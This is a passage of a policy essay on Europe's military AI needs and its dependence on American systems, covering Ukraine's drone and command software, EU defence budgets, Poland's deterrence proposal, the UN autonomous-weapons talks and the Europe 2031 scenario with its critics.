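Many European defence planners also argue for European AI on the grounds that their armies need AI to fight and can no longer count on the United States to supply it. This argument is in some ways stronger than the one about cyberattacks, but it has much less to do with the rivalry between the United States and China.

### What AI does in the war in Ukraine

Clapp calls Russia's war on Ukraine the first international conflict in which both sides have developed and used AI for military purposes. Some of this AI searches satellite images and drone footage for vehicles or gun positions, and intelligence analysts check what it finds. Other AI helps guide drones. For example, after an operator picks a target, image recognition can keep the drone on course if jamming cuts the radio link.

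AI also helps commanders combine information. Ukraine's command system, Delta, connects sensors, weapons and units from every branch of the armed forces, regardless of who made the equipment. *NATO’s digital arsenal*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, contrasts Delta with Link 16, a NATO data link from the 1990s. Computers at the time couldn't handle raw radar data from many sources, so each radar system had to identify a target before sharing it, and discarded unclear echoes as clutter. If three radars each pick up a faint echo from the same drone, all three may discard it, whereas a system that receives the raw data can match the echoes.

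Most of the measured evidence concerns drones rather than AI. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) gives an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties, and an article in E-International Relations says they account for roughly 80% of destroyed targets. Neither figure shows how many of those strikes would have failed without AI. Drones that attack on their own are apparently still rare, since activists quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* say that armies have used them only in select instances. ECFR credits Delta with much of Ukraine's progress in 2026, but this is a judgement rather than a measured effect.

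European armies may also need different things from Ukraine's. German vice admiral Carsten Stawitzki warns in the Financial Times' *Europe’s defence spending spree must fund domestic AI, official says* that Ukraine is "not a blueprint" for European rearmament. He says Ukraine built millions of drones as a workaround because it lacked weapons that Western armies have. His argument is a good reason not to copy Ukraine's purchases, but it applies less to command software, which would also help an army with tanks and jets.

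### Dependence on American systems

The International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian think tank, made the military version of claim 4 in a brief on 24 November, arguing that European members of NATO must be able to use AI in war without the United States (ICDS, 2026). They would especially need advanced models to coordinate missile strikes, jamming and other operations on land, at sea, in the air, in space and online.

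ICDS is worried about American policy as well as American technology. NATO's members had begun to agree on principles for the responsible use of military AI, and Europeans assumed that weapons bought from the United States would follow those principles. According to ICDS, competition with China then led the second Trump administration to put speed first and set aside many concerns about responsible use. A European army could therefore end up with an American system that doesn't meet the army's own rules.

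*The Neo-Prime Time* (2026), an earlier brief from the same think tank, ICDS, divides AI into three layers and argues that strategic autonomy requires either control of all three or uninterrupted access to them. The table applies this requirement to a war in which the United States withdraws its help. The figure for cloud services comes from the November brief, as reported by the Syrian state news agency SANA in *الذكاء الاصطناعي العسكري.. مسعى أوروبي للاستقلال التكنولوجي*. The last column is my estimate.

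| Layer | Europe's dependence | Minimum needed to keep fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Applications, such as command software | NATO headquarters use Maven, from the American company Palantir | Software that European staff can run and repair |
| Models | The best are American | A tested model stored on military computers |
| Chips, data centres and data | Defence and security bodies in 23 European countries rely on American cloud services | Enough computers in Europe, with copies of the data |

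NATO bought Palantir's AI system Maven in March 2025, six months after setting out its requirements, and installed it at two headquarters in Belgium and the Netherlands. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on adapting to new technology, says in Antena 3's *Țările europene din NATO vor să devină „suverane AI” față de SUA* that, as far as he knows, Palantir currently has no competition.

That may soon change. Lebanon24's *أوروبا تسعى لكسر الهيمنة التكنولوجية الأميركية داخل الناتو* reports that the German company Helsing is about to present a rival to Maven. Germany doesn't currently plan to buy Maven. It wants to start using a national system in 2027 and complete it in 2028.

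Palantir says its customers have full operational control and it can't switch its software off remotely. If so, losing Palantir's support would be less sudden than the loss of Fable 5 in June. Maven would keep working but would slowly become outdated, and if a Russian cyberattack damaged it, there might be nobody to repair it.

The United States has restricted military technology and intelligence during a war before. Britain and France gave Ukraine Storm Shadow and SCALP cruise missiles, but Ukraine initially couldn't fire them at targets inside Russia. It needed Washington's approval because the flight-planning software and data fell under American arms export rules. *Europe's Defense Dilemma* (Fix and Fiott, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the United States suspended intelligence cooperation with Ukraine, including early warnings of ballistic missiles. The suspension is stronger evidence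 for claim 4 than the 18 days without Fable 5, because Ukraine was under attack at the time.

But a European AI model would have solved neither problem. Ukraine needed flight-planning data in one case and missile warnings in the other, and a model can't issue a warning without satellite or radar data. Vandier recommends that Europe start with control over its data, including whom to share it with, rather than full technological autonomy. I think this order is right, because an army that controls its data can change its software later.

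ICDS goes further and wants Europe to build its own entire AI ecosystem. That would protect Europe better in a long break with Washington, but it would take many years, and separate systems bring risks too. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and allied defence* argues that the greatest danger is unmanaged decoupling, which could leave allies less ready in a crisis. For example, if Germany's new system couldn't exchange data with Maven, German and Dutch units might see different pictures of the same battle.

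ECFR proposes shared software whose code every participating government can inspect, with a multinational body to certify and distribute it. If Washington refused, the EU, Britain, Canada, Norway and Ukraine would build their own. A shared system seems a better aim than 27 national ones, though ECFR concedes that a parallel system would be expensive.

### "AI native" forces and their budgets

Snabe's blueprint wants every member state's military to be "AI native" by 2030, according to ABC Color's *Von der Leyen recibe una hoja de ruta para impulsar la IA* (2026). SANA describes how Snabe would get there:

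- Armed forces and space agencies would get secure computing capacity for training and running models. This could be a protected part of existing centres, and 35% of what they need should be running by early 2029.
- European developers would train systems on Ukrainian battlefield data about drones, reconnaissance and electronic warfare. Some methods would let them do this without Ukraine handing over the original data.
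- Countries would combine their defence and space data to build shared models, and would set up sites for testing drones.

The Ukrainian data may be the most valuable part, because no European exercise produces anything like it. But it will go out of date quickly, since both sides keep changing their drones and jamming. "AI native" is too vague a goal. A better one would be based on how long a brigade takes to reach a decision after spotting a target, or what share of its systems keep working for a month without American support.

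The Commission is taking comments on the plan until 22 January 2027. The European Ombudsman has opened an inquiry into possible conflicts of interest in the appointment of Snabe, who chairs the industrial group Siemens, according to Mediafax's *Europa poate învinge SUA și China în cursa inteligenței artificiale industriale*.

It's hard to say how much Europe spends on military AI, because most budgets combine it with other technology.

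| Spending | Amount | How much is for AI |
|---|---|---|
| All European defence spending, 2025 | €864 billion | A small part; it covers everything from salaries to tanks |
| Military research by the EU and its members, per year | €14.4 billion | Part |
| Projects chosen under the European Defence Fund, 2025 | €1.07 billion | Part |
| Private investment in European defence technology companies, 2025 | Nearly $9 billion | Probably a large part |
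| Unclassified AI spending by the US Defense Department, 2024 | $1.8 billion | All |

The first figure comes from the Greek think tank ELIAMEP, the second and the last from Clapp, the third from CMS's *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026), and the fourth from the German Marshall Fund (2026). Even if the whole European Defence Fund went to AI, that would be about 0.1% of European defence spending. One of the fund's projects, AIDA, is building AI agents that respond to cyberattacks, and another is developing a swarm of ten drones.

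Far more money could follow. The EU offers up to €150 billion in loans for joint arms purchases, which can include AI, and its proposed budget for 2028 to 2034 includes about €131 billion for defence and related technology. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen wants at least 10% of EU funding in this area to go to disruptive technologies such as AI. A tenth of €131 billion would be almost €1.9 billion a year, though only part of that would go to AI.

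NATO has no comparable budget for AI, because its members pay for most of their own equipment. At their July summit in Ankara, members promised to develop drones, AI models and a shared "warfighting cloud", and to make these systems work together.

### Why Russia matters more than China

European planners name Russia as the main threat far more often than China. Fix and Fiott expect Russia to remain the main source of European insecurity, with or without a ceasefire in Ukraine. *Making defence European again* (Loss, Prochwicz Jazowska and Puglierin, 2026) describes Europe as caught between "an expansionist Russia and a careless America".

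This weakens claim 2, that the US–China race forces Europe to invest. If Washington and Beijing stopped building military AI, Estonia would still need to defend itself against Russian drones. In Richardson's equations, European armies are reacting to Russia. They need AI good enough to defeat Russian forces, which is a much lower standard than matching the Pentagon. Clapp wrote in April 2025 that Russia lagged well behind the United States and China in AI, although it had a ten-year plan for autonomous weapons. Russian forces have since gained more experience of drone warfare than any army in the EU, so Russia's low rank in AI models should give European planners little reassurance.

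The US–China race still affects Europe indirectly. Russia, like anyone else, can download Chinese open-weight models, so Chinese progress may raise the standard that European defences have to meet. If ICDS is right about why American policy changed, competition with China is also making American weapons less suitable for European armies. Claim 2 is true to that extent, but the military case for investment would be almost as strong without it, because that case rests mainly on Russia's conduct and on doubts about American help.

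### Poland's call for Cold War deterrence

Poland's deputy prime minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, wants Europe to deter AI-powered attacks by threatening to retaliate. Euronews' *Europe needs Cold War-like deterrence for AI warfare, Poland says* (2026) reported his proposal on 7 November. His model is mutually assured destruction, under which the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war because each could destroy the other even after being attacked. "If you attack us, we will strike back," he said, according to Fakti.bg's *Poland calls on Europe to deter AI warfare*.

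Gawkowski also predicted that cyberattacks on Poland would increase tenfold in 2027. *Polska szykuje się na cyberwojnę. Padła mocna prognoza* (Spider's Web, 2026) points out that he gave no statistical model and didn't say which attacks he was counting. Poland's national response teams handled 272,941 incidents in 2025, 2.4 times as many as in 2024, but these include mass online fraud. By that count, his forecast would mean about 2.7 million incidents in 2027.

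The Cold War comparison has three weaknesses.

Cyberattacks are harder to trace than nuclear missiles, which satellites and radar could trace to their launch site within minutes. Defence24's *Active Deterrence Doctrine* notes that Russia often hides behind proxies and paid criminals. Gawkowski cited that week's attacks on supermarket refrigerators as a warning and named Russia and Belarus as states to watch. But France later blamed Iran for the similar attacks in October, so a country that had retaliated at once might have hit the wrong state.

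Everyone would recognise a nuclear explosion as an act of war, but Poland can't retaliate for 272,941 incidents a year. Gawkowski rejects the term "hybrid war", which CursDeGuvernare says allies use to avoid triggering Article 5, NATO's promise of collective defence. He asked whether anyone would doubt that Europe was at war if a tank destroyed a supermarket. But governments also consider how much harm an attack does, and spoiling a supermarket's food is much less harmful than killing its customers.

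Defence24 recommends that NATO publish clear limits and respond predictably whenever an attacker crosses one. This would make NATO's threat to respond easier to understand, but it would also show Russia how much it could do without punishment. A limit based on harm, such as deaths or the closure of a hospital, seems more workable than one based on whether the attacker used AI.

A state can't easily prove what its cyberweapons could do, because a weapon that exploits an unknown flaw may become useless once the other side learns of the flaw and patches it. The Soviet Union could watch American missile tests, but knowing about a missile didn't stop it from working. To keep cyberweapons ready, European governments would also have to leave some flaws unpatched, including in their own hospitals. And if they used American AI to retaliate, Washington might be able to refuse, as it did with the cruise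 missiles.

The Polish reserve general Włodzimierz Nowak complains in Geekweek's *Eksperci ocenili, jak Polska i NATO powinny reagować na cyberagresję Rosji* (2026) that NATO members can't respond quickly because they need their allies' agreement to act. He suggests answering Russian jamming of GPS by jamming Russia's own satellite navigation system. That threat is more believable than mutual destruction because it is limited and resembles the original attack.

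Gawkowski is right that an attacker who never faces consequences has little reason to stop. But even in the Cold War, the threat of destruction didn't prevent spying, sabotage or proxy wars, and most cyberattacks are more like these than like a nuclear strike. At the conference where Nowak spoke, Tomasz Florczak, who runs a Polish technology company, said the best defence is one so effective that the enemy gives up trying. Good backups and quick patching help build such a defence, and they work even when nobody knows who the attacker is.

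### Scrutiny, speed and mistakes

Sina Hoch, a doctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam, objects to the way politicians make this case. She argues in E-International Relations that the EU increasingly presents AI as a matter of survival, which makes spending look like a necessity instead of a choice. New military AI then seems to confirm that Europe must hurry, and makes calls for restraint look unrealistic.

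Some evidence suggests that scrutiny of European defence spending and military AI is weak. ENAAT (2025), a network that campaigns against the arms trade, reports that the European Parliament had no part in approving countries' plans for the €150 billion in defence loans. The trade union federation industriAll Europe complains that the EU's defence plans offer companies money without conditions. The EU's AI Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes.

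None of this shows that fear of AI is the reason, since the loans pay for many kinds of weapons and the legal basis chosen for them excluded the Parliament. Russia's invasion is also a much better reason for urgency than an imagined future war. But urgency is a reason to spend quickly on things that work, and Hoch's criticism would be much weaker if governments published what they spend on military AI and how it performs in tests.

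A second objection is that faster systems leave less time to prevent escalation. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, an Atlantic Council study carried out with NATO's chief scientist's office, supports this in part. It finds that AI's speed and the difficulty of seeing how it reaches a result create more room for error and miscalculation. But it also finds that AI doesn't by itself make nuclear war more likely, because states respond to an attack's target, damage and number of casualties.

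Faster analysis can give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a missile will land in ten minutes and analysts need six minutes to identify it. If AI can identify it in one minute, leaders have nine minutes to decide instead of four. They lose that benefit if they also let software make the decision, or if the other side lets software decide and they feel they must keep up.

The most serious objection is that mistakes can kill civilians. Suppose a system correctly marks 90% of military vehicles as targets and wrongly marks 1% of civilian ones. In a city with 50 military and 10,000 civilian vehicles, it marks 45 military vehicles and 100 civilian ones, so more than two thirds of its targets are civilian. On a front line with 500 of each, it marks 450 military vehicles and five civilian ones. An army that had tested the system only at the front could badly underestimate the danger to civilians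 in a city.

Supporters reply that a person should check each target. The European Defence Fund refuses to pay for weapons that can select and attack people without meaningful human control, according to CMS. AI might also catch some human mistakes. But a person needs enough time and information to check a target properly. An officer who has ten seconds for each of the 145 marked vehicles may approve them all.

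### The UN talks and the American command

On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva under a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to "elaborate" possible rules on autonomous weapons by 2028. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

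InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had already forced the cancellation of some formal sessions, and that some observers want countries to prepare for talks outside the UN framework. Such talks could produce a stricter treaty, but Russia would probably stay out. Ukraine, which has more reason than most countries to want every possible weapon, was among those that supported or would accept binding rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

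US defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, which would build up drones and robots across the American armed forces and join the 11 existing combatant commands. In a memo reported in Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026), Hegseth argues that cheap, precise weapons built in huge numbers now threaten expensive aircraft, ships and vehicles. That is a lesson from Ukraine more than a response to any Chinese programme, so the command is weak evidence for claim 1.

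The Pentagon aims to have its planned Autonomous Warfare Command ready by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials have set deadlines for the first steps. President Trump can create the command without a new law, but The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that its planned powers over budgets and purchases may need one. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command.

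The American push is much stronger than the UN's because it comes with money and deadlines. The US Army wants several kinds of autonomous systems, including artillery and combat vehicles, in use by fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027. That could happen before diplomats agree on a treaty text. European governments could still accept a treaty requiring human control over attacks on people without giving up much that the EU now funds, since the European Defence Fund already applies a similar rule. The decision would be harder if Russia stayed out of the treaty and its fully autonomous weapons proved faster than European weapons that need human approval to attack.

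## The Europe 2031 scenario and the replies to it

The day before Washington cut off Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, a group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors published a story in which dependence on American AI ruins Europe. *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026) follows Caroline Dubois, a French official at the European Commission who can't persuade her superiors that AI is urgent. By 2031 the EU can only become an American protectorate, side with China, or face both alone. The story spread quickly in Brussels, and much of the later debate about European AI investment has responded to it.

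### The facts behind the story

The journalist Tom Chivers turned the group's scenario into prose. According to Europe 2031 (2026), the group took limited funding from Arq Foundation, where two of the authors work, and none from the AI industry. However, some of the authors have invested in leading European AI companies, which might gain from the policies the group recommends.

Europe 2031 states that everything in its story up to June 2026 happened, apart from the characters' private lives. The events after that are speculative, and invented AI companies replace the real ones. The scenario starts from a very large gap.

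| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing capacity, June 2026 | 26.3 gigawatts | 1.8 gigawatts |
| Largest AI supercomputer | 1,250 megawatts | 83 megawatts |
| Recent fundraising by a leading developer | $122 billion (OpenAI) | €830 million (Mistral) |

The dialogue is less reliable than the figures. A fictional friend of Caroline's mocks an EU plan to attract €200 billion for data centres by 2036, comparing it to what one American company invests in a quarter. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are forecast to spend just over $700 billion in 2026, an average of about $44 billion each per quarter, so the friend exaggerates about fivefold. The plan is still small, since over ten years it would raise about a third of what those four companies are forecast to spend in 2026.

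### From dependence to an ultimatum

Several of the later events involve ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

| Date in the story | What happens | Nearest real event by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | A Chinese company publishes a model as good at hacking as Mythos, and criminals lock hospitals and local authorities out of their systems | ENISA expects open-weight models of this level by about mid-2027 |
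| Mid-2027 | The United States and China restrict open releases of frontier models | China has proposed export controls that exempt open-source technology already public |
| May 2028 | Washington forces the Netherlands to stop ASML's sales of older machines to China | A House committee found that Dutch rules allowed sales that American rules forbade |
| April 2029 | Washington rations AI by country and halves Europe's supply | Washington barred foreigners from two models for 18 days |
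| March 2031 | Washington demands control of ASML and threatens to end all access to American AI | Nothing comparable |

In the 2027 attacks, the public bodies that bought only from European suppliers pay the ransoms. Those that kept an American contract do better, although the best American models for cyber defence reach Europe two to six months late. This part of the story is a warning against the strong form of claim 4, that Europe needs AI it controls itself. Rationing in 2029 then hurts the companies that relied most on American AI, and the head of a French utility warns that its security teams are losing ground to attackers. An organisation with an American supplier and a tested fallback would have fared best in both crises.

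Europe 2031 also says that only organisations using AI for defence stand a chance in 2027. This is the strongest form of claim 3, and the scenario narrates it without offering evidence. Most of the prominent attacks of 2025 and 2026 exploited old weaknesses that the victims could have removed without AI. The scenario's account of how the crisis ends is also doubtful. Restrictions on new releases might give defenders time to catch up, but criminals would still have the copies they had already downloaded.

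Europe 2031 contains little about military defence, and nobody invades Europe. When the EU votes on trade retaliation against the rationing, Poland and the Baltic states refuse because they fear Russia and need American protection. Military dependence therefore weakens Europe's position on AI, rather than the reverse. The worst security failure is espionage. At the final talks in 2031, an AI model has penetrated the European leaders' communications, and two American officials are listening to the model through headphones.

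The story's own figures raise a problem for its main lesson. The United States has 15 times as much compute as Europe in June 2026 and about 12 times as much in March 2031. Europe's capacity grows tenfold and its relative position improves slightly, but Europe still collapses, because Washington decides to ration AI and Europe fails to agree on a response. A much larger European share might have changed Washington's decision, but the story does not show this.

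### What the authors recommend

Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) calls Europe's current response ten to a hundred times too small and makes five recommendations:

1. Build tens of gigawatts of computing capacity in Europe, partly with American companies, in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI.
2. Form a small coalition with countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, which also control parts of the AI supply chain.
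3. Make it easier for firms to reorganise around AI, as in Denmark, while supporting and retraining workers who lose their jobs.
4. Expand robotics and industrial AI, and screen foreign takeovers of manufacturers.
5. Offer voters a positive account of what AI could do for them.

The first is by far the most expensive. Europe 2031 forecasts about 373 gigawatts of AI computing worldwide by 2031, with 21 gigawatts in Europe if policy stays as it is. Raising Europe's share to 15% would take about 56 gigawatts. The EU's planned gigafactories cost roughly €30 billion for 0.93 gigawatts, and at that price the extra 35 gigawatts would cost €1.1 trillion. Europe 2031 expects American companies to pay for much of this if Europe cuts permit times from two years to three months.

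Timing is a bigger weakness. The group itself estimates that most of the extra capacity would open in 2030 or 2031, after the ransomware wave, the first dispute over ASML and the rationing. Half-built data centres might give Europe some influence earlier, because their owners would have money at stake, but they wouldn't protect hospitals in 2027.

*Europe 2031* doesn't present its story as a prediction and gives no probability for any step. If each of the five events in the table had a 70% chance once the one before it had happened, the chance of all five would be 17%. Any one of them could still harm Europe, so the low combined probability doesn't refute the argument, but preparing for them is expensive. Frederike Kaltheuner, in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, shares the authors' urgency but not their confidence in the scenario. If AI progress stalled, Europe could be left with data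 centres it didn't need, and with looser planning and labour rules that it had accepted only to get them.

### Caudron's case for leaving the race

Jo Caudron's *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* is the most direct reply. Caudron wants Europe to stop trying to build the most powerful models and to compete instead at using AI well throughout the economy. He advises executives on transforming their businesses, so wider adoption would also bring him work.

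Caudron compares a frontier model to a Ferrari, which is useless for improving public transport in Paris, where minibuses and cargo bikes work better. Likewise, last year's AI model can handle most of what offices and public services need, often more cheaply. This is persuasive for translating a letter or summarising a file. But Caudron admits that a Ferrari is useful in a police chase, and cyber defence is much more like a chase than a bus route, because the defender's needs depend on how fast the attacker is.

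His second objection is that building American data centres in Europe would increase the dependence it is supposed to reduce. American law applies to American companies abroad, so Washington could still order them to cut off European customers. Zach Meyers, quoted in The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, likewise thinks such a partnership would give Europe a false sense of security. He would rather Europe invested in chipmaking machines, chip packaging and specialised models. Daan Juijn, who co-wrote the scenario, replies that Europe could cut the power to data centres on its soil.

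That threat has some force. If Washington ordered an American company to stop serving Europeans from a data centre in Spain, the Spanish government couldn't make the company run its model. But it could stop the company from using the data centre's chips for American customers. The threat is strongest when the company has no spare chips elsewhere. Carrying it out would also hurt any Europeans whose other services run in the same building.

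### Whether a great power could afford to use its advantage

Caudron uses a bolder premise to argue that the danger of foreign domination can be ignored. He says no superpower can risk using decisive military, geopolitical or economic AI capabilities, because doing so would bring down the whole world order.

This is plausible for the most extreme uses. A country that tried to disarm a nuclear rival would risk annihilation if the attempt failed, and a country that bankrupted Europe would lose one of its largest export markets. But nuclear deterrence works between states that can hit back. If Europe has no comparable capability, it has to hope that an attack on Europe would also harm the attacker, or that an ally would respond.

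The premise is much weaker for limited uses. Washington barred foreigners from two AI models in June and suspended intelligence cooperation with Ukraine in October, and the world order survived both. Secret uses have even smaller consequences, since a state that reads another government's messages may face none until someone finds out. The premise also doesn't apply to criminals, who have no stake in preserving the world order.

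The cost of a cut-off to the United States depends largely on whether compute is scarce. Suppose Europeans buy a quarter of an American company's AI services and Washington halves their allowance. If waiting American customers take the freed capacity at the same price, the company loses no revenue. If they pay 10% less, it loses 1.25% of its revenue, and if nobody is waiting, it loses 12.5%. Juijn and colleagues assume severe scarcity in 2029. A sign of scarcity had already appeared in spring 2026, when the White House opposed wider access to Mythos partly because Anthropic's capacity was limited.

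So the premise fails as a general rule, and Europe can't rely on it for protection. Caudron's advice on adoption can stand without it, since using AI well would be worthwhile even if great powers were willing to misuse theirs. But it doesn't follow that Europe can do without frontier models for defence.

### Three positions in between

Independent experts wrote *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) between May and September without money from companies, governments or EU institutions. The paper calls guaranteed access to frontier AI crucial. Europe could build such AI or secure access to foreign models, and the paper concentrates on foreign models because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. The Europe 2031 scenario takes a similar position. It questions whether Europe can still compete in language models and calls for guaranteed access to American ones.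 The strategy leaves out military AI and how best to spread the use of AI, so it doesn't answer Caudron's main proposal.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, tries to avoid betting on one forecast. CFG's *AI Preparedness* describes five futures:

- **Plateau:** progress slows.
- **Big AI:** a few companies dominate.
- **Arms Race:** the United States and China compete over AI as a strategic weapon.
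- **Diplomacy:** a serious incident, or strong evidence of danger, leads governments to cooperate.
- **Takeoff:** AI automates its own development.

Its evaluators rated more than 40 policies and kept 20 that they judged useful in all five scenarios. Six are especially urgent, including AI-powered cyber defence for critical infrastructure, special zones for data centres, and pay close to industry levels for AI experts in government. The ratings are informed opinions rather than measurements, but the method is sensible because some needs, such as protecting hospitals from attackers, exist whether AI progress slows or speeds up.

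CFG also warns governments against picking only some of the 20 policies, because it sees them as a system. This makes the plan robust to different technical futures, but hard to adopt in full. If each policy had an independent 80% chance of adoption, all 20 would pass only about 1% of the time. CFG rates one of the six urgent policies, a unified European capital market, as politically difficult. The warning seems too strict, though, since better cyber defence would help even if the EU never harmonised its insolvency laws.

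*The AI Storm* (2026), a policy brief by Antonio Calcara of the Brussels research centre CSDS, questions whether the American boom will last. It discusses three recent shocks: Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia, investors' doubts that AI infrastructure will earn enough, and American voters' opposition to data centres. Calcara wants Europe to put most of its resources into its industrial strengths, keep investing in other parts of the AI supply chain, and change course as technology and markets change.

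A financial crash would probably make chips cheaper, which would benefit governments that had waited to buy them. American companies short of revenue would depend more on their European customers and lose more from a cut-off, which would make Caudron's premise more believable. But the same companies might abandon data centres they had promised to build in Europe. Existing models would also still be as good at hacking as before the crash. The internet kept growing after the dot-com bubble burst in 2000. Juijn and colleagues think talk of a bubble already misled European officials in 2025, when disappointment with GPT-5 distracted them from rapid progress in AI programming.

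### Four courses for Europe

These proposals amount to four broad courses of action, which governments can combine. Only the first has a published price, and the other entries are rough judgements.

| Course | Cost | Time needed | Threat it meets | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete at the frontier | About €800 billion over three years | At least three years, probably more | A long American cut-off | Europe stops halfway and remains a year behind |
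| Concentrate on industry and adoption | Mostly companies' own spending | Months for office software, years for factories | Economic decline | Firms come to depend on models that others can withdraw |
| Secure access through allies and open-weight models | Low: testers, negotiators and reserve computers | Months | Cyberattacks and short cut-offs | Washington and Beijing restrict access at the same time |
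| Seek international limits | Little public money, but possibly slower growth | A year or more for principles, longer for binding rules | Loss of control and an unsafe race | A great power refuses or cheats |

The €800 billion comes from Soumaya Keynes's column in The Straits Times, which treats the idea as a fantasy. IPS Journal's *Less hype, more power?* shows the gap in investors' valuations, with Mistral at €11 billion, OpenAI at $850 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion. An article from the Brussels university VUB calls a competitive European model "simply impossible", mainly because the best models help their developers build better ones. "Impossible" is too strong, since money and talent might achieve it, but this advantage is a good reason to expect that €800 billion today wouldn't be enough in three years. This course makes sense only for governments that expect a long cut-off and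 would pay almost anything to withstand it.

Adoption costs less and could bring benefits soon, but it wouldn't free Europe from great-power competition. Marielle Düh argues in Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* (2026) that Beijing is also concentrating on spreading AI use and gaining global influence. European manufacturers would therefore still face strong Chinese competitors.

They might also become more dependent on American suppliers. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, considers it dangerous to let factories integrate American frontier models. A manufacturer could limit the danger by testing each important process with a second model before relying on the first. This would reduce efficiency somewhat, but it would be cheaper than stopping production if access to the first model were cut off.

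Access through allies and open-weight models is the quickest option. Global Times' *Europe's AI 'awakening moment'* calls open-weight models the cheapest available tool for sovereignty. The Chinese state owns the newspaper and would like Europeans to use Chinese models, but its October export proposals could delay later versions.

The quality of Chinese models is harder to judge. In *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, Barczentewicz explains that many observers distrusted Chinese benchmark scores because developers had prepared their models for the tests. Such a model may do worse at real work, such as finding software flaws. A European agency could check this in a few weeks by giving Chinese and American models the same unpublished programs to examine.

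### The Manchester Compact and limits on the race

Britain is trying the fourth course. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

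The G20 is a reasonable place to try, because the United States, China and the EU all belong to it. But the compact doesn't yet limit computing power or model capabilities. Disclosure and independent checks could make a later limit easier to enforce, but they wouldn't slow anyone down by themselves. CFG suggests that Europe could help by providing neutral verification, for example by tracking AI chips and keeping records that nobody can alter unnoticed.

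Reactions to an earlier appeal show how hard agreement will be. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to slow the improvement of AI. *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), an article in Eunews by the civic movement Eumans, reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him, but President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated. China's foreign ministry condemned "vicious competition", partly in response to Amodei's wish to keep restricting China's access to chips.

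Amodei also argued that developers in democratic countries shouldn't slow down by more than America's lead over China. If that lead is two to three months, as the businessman Alvin Graylin estimated in spring, they could slow down by only that much. A longer slowdown needs China's agreement, and the chip controls meant to widen the lead make that agreement harder to get.

The mathematical models of a pause give more reason for hope, since even selfish states may stop if they fear a catastrophe enough. Neither Washington nor Beijing has acted as if it fears one that much. In the scenario's epilogue, Caroline regrets that Europe had no way to slow things down, and thinks it might have made the great powers talk if it had built up some leverage. That is an argument for pursuing the compact alongside other measures.

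### Disputes about facts and disputes about dependence

Some of these disagreements are about facts, and evidence can narrow them. The most important is about how fast AI will advance. The recent evidence on cyberattacks favours the scenario, since AISI didn't expect any model released in 2026 to solve its Zero Energy test and two of them did. This is weaker evidence about how soon AI will transform the whole economy, because companies also have to reorganise their work and persuade customers.

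Other questions of fact are whether compute will stay scarce, how far open-weight models trail in real use, and whether American companies would resist an order that put their European data centres at risk. Governments can watch compute prices, test the models themselves and study how companies respond to the next dispute. They can buy reserve servers before these questions are settled.

No test can determine how much dependence is acceptable. Suppose two governments agree on the cost of a damaging cut-off and on a 20% chance of one each year. One may still pay several times the expected loss to avoid depending on another country, as people do when they insure a house, while the other may prefer to spend the money on nurses. They may also disagree about whether it is worse to depend on an American service that Washington can stop or on a Chinese model whose next version Beijing may withhold.

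Juijn and colleagues would have Europe suspend many ordinary rules for data centres, as well as spend money, to save the European social model elsewhere. Caffarra objects mainly to the idea that Europe should sacrifice almost anything for frontier models, and less to the belief that it needs them. With better forecasts of AI progress, both sides would know how urgent the choice is, but voters would still have to decide which rules and protections they are willing to give up.
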